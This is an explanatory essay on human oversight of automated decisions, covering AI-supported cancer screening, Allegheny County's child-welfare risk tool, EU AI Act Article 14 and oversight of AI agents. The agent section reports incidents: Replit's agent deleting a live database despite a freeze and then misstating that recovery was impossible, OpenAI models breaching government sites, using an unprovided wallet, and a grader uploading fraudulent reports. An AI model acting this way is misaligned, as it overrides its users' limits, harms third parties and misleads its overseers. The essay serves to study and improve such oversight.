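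PRAIM provides a rare count of the cancers found through the human check. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one in six for the other recalls in that group. At two readings per mammogram and an average of 39 seconds per reading, radiologists spent about 170 hours reading these mammograms for each cancer they found.

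Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The gain in cancers found would have fallen from 17.6 to 16.7 percent, and recalls would have fallen by 15 percent. Some women would have avoided a needless recall, but 20 women with cancer would have been diagnosed later. Jessie Gommers, quoted by ecancer, says that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one person read every mammogram in the trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

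### How the experiment and the trials can both be right

A radiologist can be bad at catching the AI's errors and still find more cancers with it than without it. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the AI's advice is wrong, while MASAI and PRAIM measured screening with AI as a whole, including the far more numerous cases in which the AI was right or made no difference.

Whether the AI's advice improves or reduces accuracy overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists at every level of experience would rate 75 percent of mammograms correctly without help, and that their accuracy with right and wrong advice matches the experiment. The advice would then help very experienced radiologists if it was wrong less than 20 percent of the time, and inexperienced ones if it was wrong less than 8 percent of the time. In the experiment it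 was wrong 30 percent of the time, which is above both limits. Researchers often also raise the share of cancers to keep such tests short. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set in which half the women had cancer, about 100 times the share in Swedish screening.

Radiologists in the trials also had more reason to doubt the AI's alarms than those in the experiment, where the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. In MASAI, radiologists found no cancer in 13 of every 14 mammograms with the highest score, so they got constant practice at disagreeing with the AI. They had less reason to doubt low scores, which were almost always right.

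PRAIM contains a hint that the bias also occurs in real screening. Among mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 0.13 cancers per 1,000, while those in the group without AI, who couldn't see the tag, found 0.23. These rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of software may have affected them. If seeing the tag did make radiologists less careful, they missed about 16 cancers in the AI group as a result. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses, though the other radiologist might have caught some of those anyway. On these figures, the AI's help outweighed the harm from automation bias many times over.

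How radiologists work with AI could change over time. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 20 percent more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, and 29 percent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Lång and colleagues warn that once trials have shown AI to be safe, people may come to rely on it too much.

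### Colonoscopy without the AI

Heavy reliance on AI can also affect how doctors work when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

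In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

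Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, so both the patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates were partly due to luck.

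Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. In the Polish clinics, however, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload could explain this more simply than a loss of skill, because it would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Data from comparable clinics that had no AI during the same months would have helped to identify the cause, but the study did not include any.

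If the AI did cause the drop, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that it made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. The doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to spot an adenoma, since they had nearly 28 years' experience on average and were still doing almost half their examinations without AI. Regular practice without automation, the usual remedy, may therefore not be enough, because these doctors were already getting plenty. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra growths they missed were probably among the less dangerous ones.

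Later evidence points against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal. Budzyń and colleagues want trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in random order.

If this loss of skill is real, it would also affect how trials of AI should be interpreted. When the same doctors work in both groups, using AI on some days might make them worse on the others, which would make the AI look better than it is. MASAI's radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI, but in their sessions without it they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial, so there is no sign that using AI had made their unaided reading worse.

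## Risk scores in public decisions and the legal duty of human oversight

Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists bad advice to study how they respond to it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers making real decisions were shown some wrong risk scores for about a year and a half because of a software fault. Researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

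### The Allegheny screening tool

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Closing a report too soon can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation intrudes on a family and can end with a child in foster care. State law requires an investigation for certain allegations of abuse, but staff have discretion over the rest, which mostly concern neglect.

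Caseworkers who screen child welfare calls in Allegheny County can look up hundreds of items about the child and the adults in the household, including earlier welfare cases, jail records and behavioural health records, but they may not have time to read them all. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed this information into a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as an aid to these caseworkers. It estimates how likely it is that safety problems will be serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years.

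The first version had a second model, which estimated the chance of another call about the same child. Each point on the scale covered 5 percent of past cases, and staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household. If a child's removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could override this default and close the report, but had to document the reasons.

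### Wrong scores in real cases

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traced the fault to live database queries that sometimes returned a zero instead of a count or a "yes". A family with a long welfare history could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but in some cases the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

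De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed and recalculated scores for 11,802 reports that staff had been free to investigate or close. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated the same share of reports at a given displayed score, whether or not it was correct. They did not:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
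| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |

Reports that should have carried the mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often, regardless of the score the tool displayed. Later events also suggest that staff chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

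Staff were worse at recognising false alarms than at recognising scores that were too low. Supervisors and call workers closed 43 percent of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, but they also closed 34 percent of all reports with that label. If the recalculated label counts as the right answer, the miss rate m is 0.57 and the false override rate f is just under 0.34, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.3. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for scores that were too low. The weaker reviewer in the earlier worked example had a sensitivity of 3.

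These figures probably understate the workers' skill, because a correctly calculated label is still only a forecast. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that even children with the highest possible score leave home less than half the time, so a supervisor who closed a correctly labelled report may have been right about that family.

### Records the workers could check

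Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, Allegheny's staff had other sources to consult. They had the details of the phone call, and the county's database still showed the history that the tool had lost. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the other sources and this experience both helped, and ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

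The order of work may have helped too. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed call workers in 2021 for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The workers gathered information and recommended whether to investigate before they ran the tool. A supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score and made the final decision. The safety net in Germany's breast screening study used the same order.

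This order suggests a simpler explanation for the results, which is that staff may not have detected any errors. Someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose true risk was higher, because the records indicated that risk. But staff did not ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before, and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. The overall share of reports investigated stayed near 45 percent. Most likely, the score shifted some decisions, and the workers' own reading of the file limited the damage when the score was wrong.

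There is no sign that this led anyone in the call centre to find the fault. The tool displayed a score without the data used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have noticed the false zeros if the screen had shown them, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. People can compensate for a fault in many individual cases while it continues to affect everyone else.

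### Race, and what to compare the workers with

About half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, while 13.5 percent of the county's population is Black. To find out whether workers reduced or worsened the tool's racial disparities, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The rule would have led to investigations for 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children in the reports, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

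The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, ran the numbers again:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
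| Tool alone, mandatory labels only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main result held, although the comparison is slightly uneven because the rule would lead to investigations of about 59 percent of these children, while the workers investigated about 47 percent. But a rule that followed only the mandatory labels would lead to investigations of only 27 percent, and its gap would still be wider than the workers'. The result on accuracy did not hold. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

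Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among reports with the highest scores, where the default was to investigate. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. Their method also assumes that nothing else in 2016 affected Black and white families differently, though they found no sign of diverging trends beforehand. The overall gap widened again in later years,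 but the narrowing among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

Cheng and colleagues credit the workers' discretion with reducing disparities, while Rittenhouse and colleagues find the largest reduction where discretion was most limited. They can both be right, because the tool's default may have constrained some workers whose decisions showed unusually large disparities, while workers as a group corrected some of the disparities in the tool's recommendations. Neither study can establish how large the disparity should be, because nobody can directly observe which children were in danger.

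The ACLU objects to design choices that overrides cannot fix. The tool predicts a child welfare decision that it also influences, and it uses parts of a family's past that the family cannot change. It also gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child. In the ACLU's hypothetical example, a call about a five-year-old with a score of 5 is labeled high risk because a 15-year-old in the same home scores 18. Under this policy, 33 percent of Black households count as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. A call worker who sees only the label can't tell which child's score produced it.

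### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Allegheny chose to keep people in charge of its tool, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for many such systems. As adopted in 2024, the article applies to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, border control and decisions about public benefits. Others are parts of products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices.

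Article 14 does not cover several of the machines in the earlier sections. The Act exempts military systems, so weapons fall under rules like the US directive on autonomy, and it leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own safety laws. The annex does not name tools for screening child welfare reports. Whether Article 14 would cover a European version of Allegheny's tool may depend on whether an investigation counts as a decision about public assistance.

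Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, above all when the system makes recommendations that people then act on
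- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum work is exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same look-alikes for a match.

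Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but an overseer can know about the bias and still not know which recommendations are wrong. The article also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch or how many correct outputs they may overturn.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products. As of December 2026, there is therefore no enforcement record by which to judge whether Article 14 works.

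### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that legal duties of human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies from several countries. Some forbid or restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

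Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and their overrides can introduce new bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Kentucky, where judges deciding bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The second argument is that if overseers cannot catch a tool's errors, requiring oversight makes a faulty tool look safer than it is. An agency can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing out that an official always has the last word. When a decision turns out badly, that official takes the blame, while the supplier and the managers who bought the tool escape it. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown fits this pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about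 oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and could reject the tool.

Allegheny is only a partial counterexample to the first argument. Staff there did depart from wrong scores, particularly those that were too low, but they had unusually good sources of their own. The second argument doesn't depend on overseers being useless, since an agency could cite the Allegheny result to defend a tool whose overseers see only the score.

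### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two combined. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

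| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions, such as classifying an image | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as writing | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

In one experiment, people sorted photographs of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent, less than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can often tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it reject the AI's correct answers along with its wrong ones.

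The last row of the table is the most troubling for a duty of oversight. Agencies tend to buy a tool because they expect it to outperform their staff, and when the tool did outperform people, adding a person lowered performance, as the arithmetic of a check would suggest. However, most of these experiments measured average performance, which gives no extra weight to preventing a disaster.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems they tested are now far out of date. Newer systems are stronger, which would move more tasks into the last row. They can also discuss their answers, which may help people judge those answers or may simply persuade people to accept them. The pooled figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The finding about who is stronger is more likely to last, because it follows from how errors combine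 and not from any particular system.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised field trial of a tool similar to Allegheny's in another American county, with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73 percent of decisions. No score triggered a default decision, and the teams were completely free to disregard it.

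Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so the reduction did not come from simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching for a family's history and let them consider what had changed since. Using hospital records to measure the result strengthens the study because these records do not depend on the welfare agency's own decisions.

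The trial randomised access to the tool, so it establishes that people with the tool did better than people without it. Judging the value of oversight also requires comparing them with the tool alone, which Grimon and Mills could only do through estimates. These suggest that people using the tool did better than the tool alone on both child safety and fairness. Testing the tool by itself would have been the most direct way to find out whether oversight helps, but the legal duty of oversight ruled it out, and it was also impossible in practice.

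### Making the duty testable

One reply to Green is to keep the duty of human oversight but require proof that it works. This partly agrees with Green, who also wants evidence before an agency adopts a tool. Gaube and colleagues define oversight in a way that allows such proof, because they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under that definition, an official's signature on every decision does not show that oversight is effective.

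Human oversight can have three increasingly demanding aims. The person may have to take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to achieve a better result than either could alone. An agency that has to state which of these it is promising can no longer use the word "oversight" to avoid saying what the person is expected to do.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, observe that human review can exist on paper and fail in practice if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Gaube and colleagues would add expertise. An agency could check each of these conditions before any harm occurs:

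| Condition | In Allegheny | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff could inspect the records behind a score | Whether overseers catch fewer errors on busy days |
| Expertise | Staff had screened calls before the tool existed | Whether people trained since then do as well |
| Evidence | The call and the county's database | How often overseers open a source other than the machine's output |
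| Authority | Supervisors could close a "mandatory" report if they gave reasons | How often overseers overturn an output, and whether doing so costs them anything |

Dividing working hours by caseload can show when officials lack time for review. An official who has to clear 100 files in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. Whether officials looked at the evidence is harder to check without records of what they viewed. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, it expected call workers to review a family's data but could not confirm that they had. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that the person write down the reason for a decision in their own words, that the system display the exact passages supporting its claims, and that high-risk actions require confirmation through an independent channel.

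Meeting all four conditions doesn't prove that overseers catch errors, so an agency should measure that too. It can have staff judge past cases into which a tester has inserted errors, since feeding false scores into live child protection work would be unethical. If staff catch all of 29 planted errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten of that kind. If they miss two, the test needs 61 planted errors for the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that staff wrongly overturn fewer than 1 percent of correct outputs, the agency needs them to review 299 correct outputs without overturning any. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so staff who pass may still miss more in live work, and passing should be only a minimum requirement.

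These tests work better for tasks with a known right answer, such as checking whether two photographs show the same person, than for forecasts. A planted error can show whether staff notice a false zero in the data, but not whether they were right to leave a particular child at home. To learn that, an agency has to track outcomes, as Grimon and Mills did. The law may forbid the agency to remove the overseers, but the agency can still vary how they work. It could randomly assign some reports to staff who see the score first and others to staff who judge the case before seeing it, or compare one reviewer with two.

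People who see only one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers or auditors look for patterns across many outputs. Allegheny's fault was the kind that needs systemic oversight. A routine that recalculated each day's scores from the stored records and compared them with the scores shown on screen could have revealed the fault within days, without relying on a call worker to notice a missing jail record.

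## AI agents with access to live computer systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works towards a goal in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Actions can include searching the web, running commands, changing a database or making a payment. An agent can therefore act on bad data by itself, whereas in Allegheny County a false zero from a database led to a wrong score on a screen, which affected a family only once a person acted on it.

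An agent with access to a company's database can delete every customer record with one short command, before anyone has time to read the command. An agent with access to cloud services, which are computers rented over the internet, can shut down programs that thousands of people are using. An agent on the open internet can harm organisations that don't know it exists and can't switch it off.

What an agent may do depends on its instructions and its access rights. The instructions are text that the model usually follows, whereas other software enforces the access rights. For example, if the agent's database account can only read data, the database rejects any delete command the agent sends.

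### Replit: a freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from a user's description. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change (Fortune, 2025). The agent was also instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin made the loss public on 18 July.

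The freeze and the rule about showing changes were both instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production (live) database, which he said "should never be possible". The agent's access rights evidently let it change live data while doing development work.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce plausible but false explanations for its actions. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier version, but he tried it and it worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. Masad said Replit also had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. If Lemkin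 had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer.

Replit offered Lemkin a refund and, within days, began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode that would let the agent discuss changes but prevent it from making them, so a freeze would no longer depend on the agent following instructions. Nearly everything known about the incident comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad, so the details of the agent's access remain unclear.

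### The Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website researchers use to look up totals for Australian health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public parts of the service without authorisation. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was training and evaluating an experimental model, which it did not intend to release and which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

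The model was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them. It gained access to non-public parts of the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, and left files behind. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

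OpenAI's Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what followed. Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026) also covers the meetings at which OpenAI could have raised the matter.

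| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles and apparently doesn't mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency running the portal keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
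| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials their first technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public |

OpenAI's email about its agents' breach of Australian government websites came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account. But OpenAI reported no evidence in the email that the model had accessed credentials, and its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The portal's weakness also remained open to anyone else who found it during the delay, so an incomplete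 warning in August would have been more useful.

The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. OpenAI blocked live internet access in its research environments, where models now read stored copies of web pages. It also added monitoring that calls staff to review suspicious activity, which it says would have detected the June breach. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that staff can now stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

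In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for standards that would require companies to report such incidents quickly (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). A reporting duty would have shortened the 29 days, but the 54 days before them depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own models.

### Too many runs for people to watch

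OpenAI's review covered billions of runs by these agents, too many for people to have watched directly. At one second per run, one person would need about 32 years to check a billion. Companies therefore have other AI models do much of the checking.

These checkers make mistakes too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model got past the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model that graded its work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. Such errors matter because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. In October, another OpenAI grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

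Forlini counts 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many of the billions of runs had live internet access and how many incidents the review missed.

### Approval prompts

A person who uses an agent at work can supervise it more closely. Many coding tools pause the agent before certain actions and show the user the proposed command or file change. The user can allow the action once, allow all actions of that kind, or refuse.

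An approval prompt might show a one-line command that deletes a folder called "old_data", but not what the folder contains, whether another program uses it, or whether the agent is connected to a test computer or the live one. The user needs to know these things to judge the command.

The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. This rate is almost no guide to how many dangerous requests users catch, because dangerous requests are too rare to affect it much. Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous and users refuse 7 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the work done differently. They would then approve 92.95 percent of all requests if they caught every dangerous one, and 93.00 percent if they caught none.

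Dangerous requests are also hard to catch because they are rare. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a user who answers 100 a day would see one about every 20 working days. Approving harmless requests without reading them saves time and has no bad result, so it becomes a habit. The dangerous request then appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless ones. Reading every prompt carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take almost 17 hours for each dangerous request.

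Some users stop answering approval prompts. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which works for mistakes that develop slowly but not for a deletion that takes a second.

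*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" and argues that it is part of a larger problem. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of actions and judging whether each step is safe. Handing the work to the agent also gives them less practice at the skills they need to judge it. The paper cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

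They also describe a possible feedback loop that would make agents harder to supervise without anyone intending it. If a company trains its agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training may favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence for lost skills comes largely from users' own reports and from studies of other activities, including essay writing, and it gives no figure for how many dangerous requests people approve after a long session. Its central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", is therefore plausible but unproven for agents. The case against relying on approval prompts is strong without this claim, because even a fully skilled user would struggle to find one bad request in 2,000.

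Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Users will probably still adapt somewhat, but they can do so either by learning which authorisation requests matter or by clicking through them all.

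### Right once and right every time

Users may also supervise an agent less closely because it has done the same job correctly before. Suppose a model gets 97 percent of easy questions right on a single try. If it always failed the same 3 percent, it would get the rest right every time. If it instead had an independent 3 percent chance of failing any question on each try, it would get only about 86 percent of the questions right on all of five tries (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will be right every time, even on an easy question.

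Inconsistency matters more in long tasks because each step is another chance to fail. If every step succeeded 97 percent of the time and one failure ruined the task, an agent would complete only 5 percent of 100-step tasks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Current agents do much better on many long tasks, partly because they can notice a failed step and try again. An agent that repaired nine in ten of its errors would complete 74 percent (0.997¹⁰⁰). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, though newer models have since improved.

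Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on the system the agent is working in. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can correct it after a test fails, but one that deletes the only copy of a database can't restore it, even if it notices the mistake immediately.

### Limits outside the agent

Engineers can set limits on an agent that hold even when the model makes a bad decision, just as an interlock works whether or not a factory robot is behaving correctly. The limits that would have helped differ between the two incidents.

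| Measure | Replit deletion | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | A read-only account would have prevented it | Little use, since OpenAI had not given the agent any rights on the portal |
| Separate test and live systems | The agent would have deleted only test data | No use, since the portal belonged to someone else |
| Isolated environment | Would have helped only if the live database was outside it | Would have kept the agent from reaching the portal |
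| Reversible actions and backups | Made recovery possible | Cannot take back information once it is out |
| Approval for irreversible steps | Would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse | Impractical across billions of training runs |

Minimal permissions means giving an agent only the access rights its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, an agent that writes a sales report can use an account that can only read the sales tables. It must also have no access to passwords for other accounts. Forlini describes an OpenAI model that found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and made a payment from the wallet to complete a task.

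When test and live systems are separate, the agent works on a copy of the live system, preferably filled with invented data. A separate process then checks the agent's changes and applies them to the live system. The copy must closely resemble the live system, or changes that work in the test may fail when customers depend on them.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts what an agent can reach over a network. A list of approved websites would not necessarily have prevented the Medicare breach, because the portal was a public source of the statistics the agent needed and could have been on the list. Stored copies of websites are safer, since the agent's requests never reach the real site. However, the agent cannot see anything newer than the copy, so this method works better for training than for tasks such as booking a flight.

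Engineers can make many actions reversible. For example, a database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. Backups can restore data lost in other ways, but an agent that can delete the database must not be able to delete its backups. Staff also need to practise restoring them. A company that makes a backup every night can still lose up to a day's work. Payments to strangers and emails containing confidential data are harder to reverse.

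With these measures, fewer actions need a person's approval. In the earlier example, a user read 2,000 requests for each dangerous one. If only one request in 50 is irreversible, and every dangerous request is among them, the user has to read just 40. At 30 seconds each, that takes 20 minutes instead of almost 17 hours. Dangerous requests should also be easier to spot when they make up one in 40 of the requests the user reads, rather than one in 2,000. Assigning the second radiologist to the mammograms where most of the cancers were had a similar benefit in MASAI.

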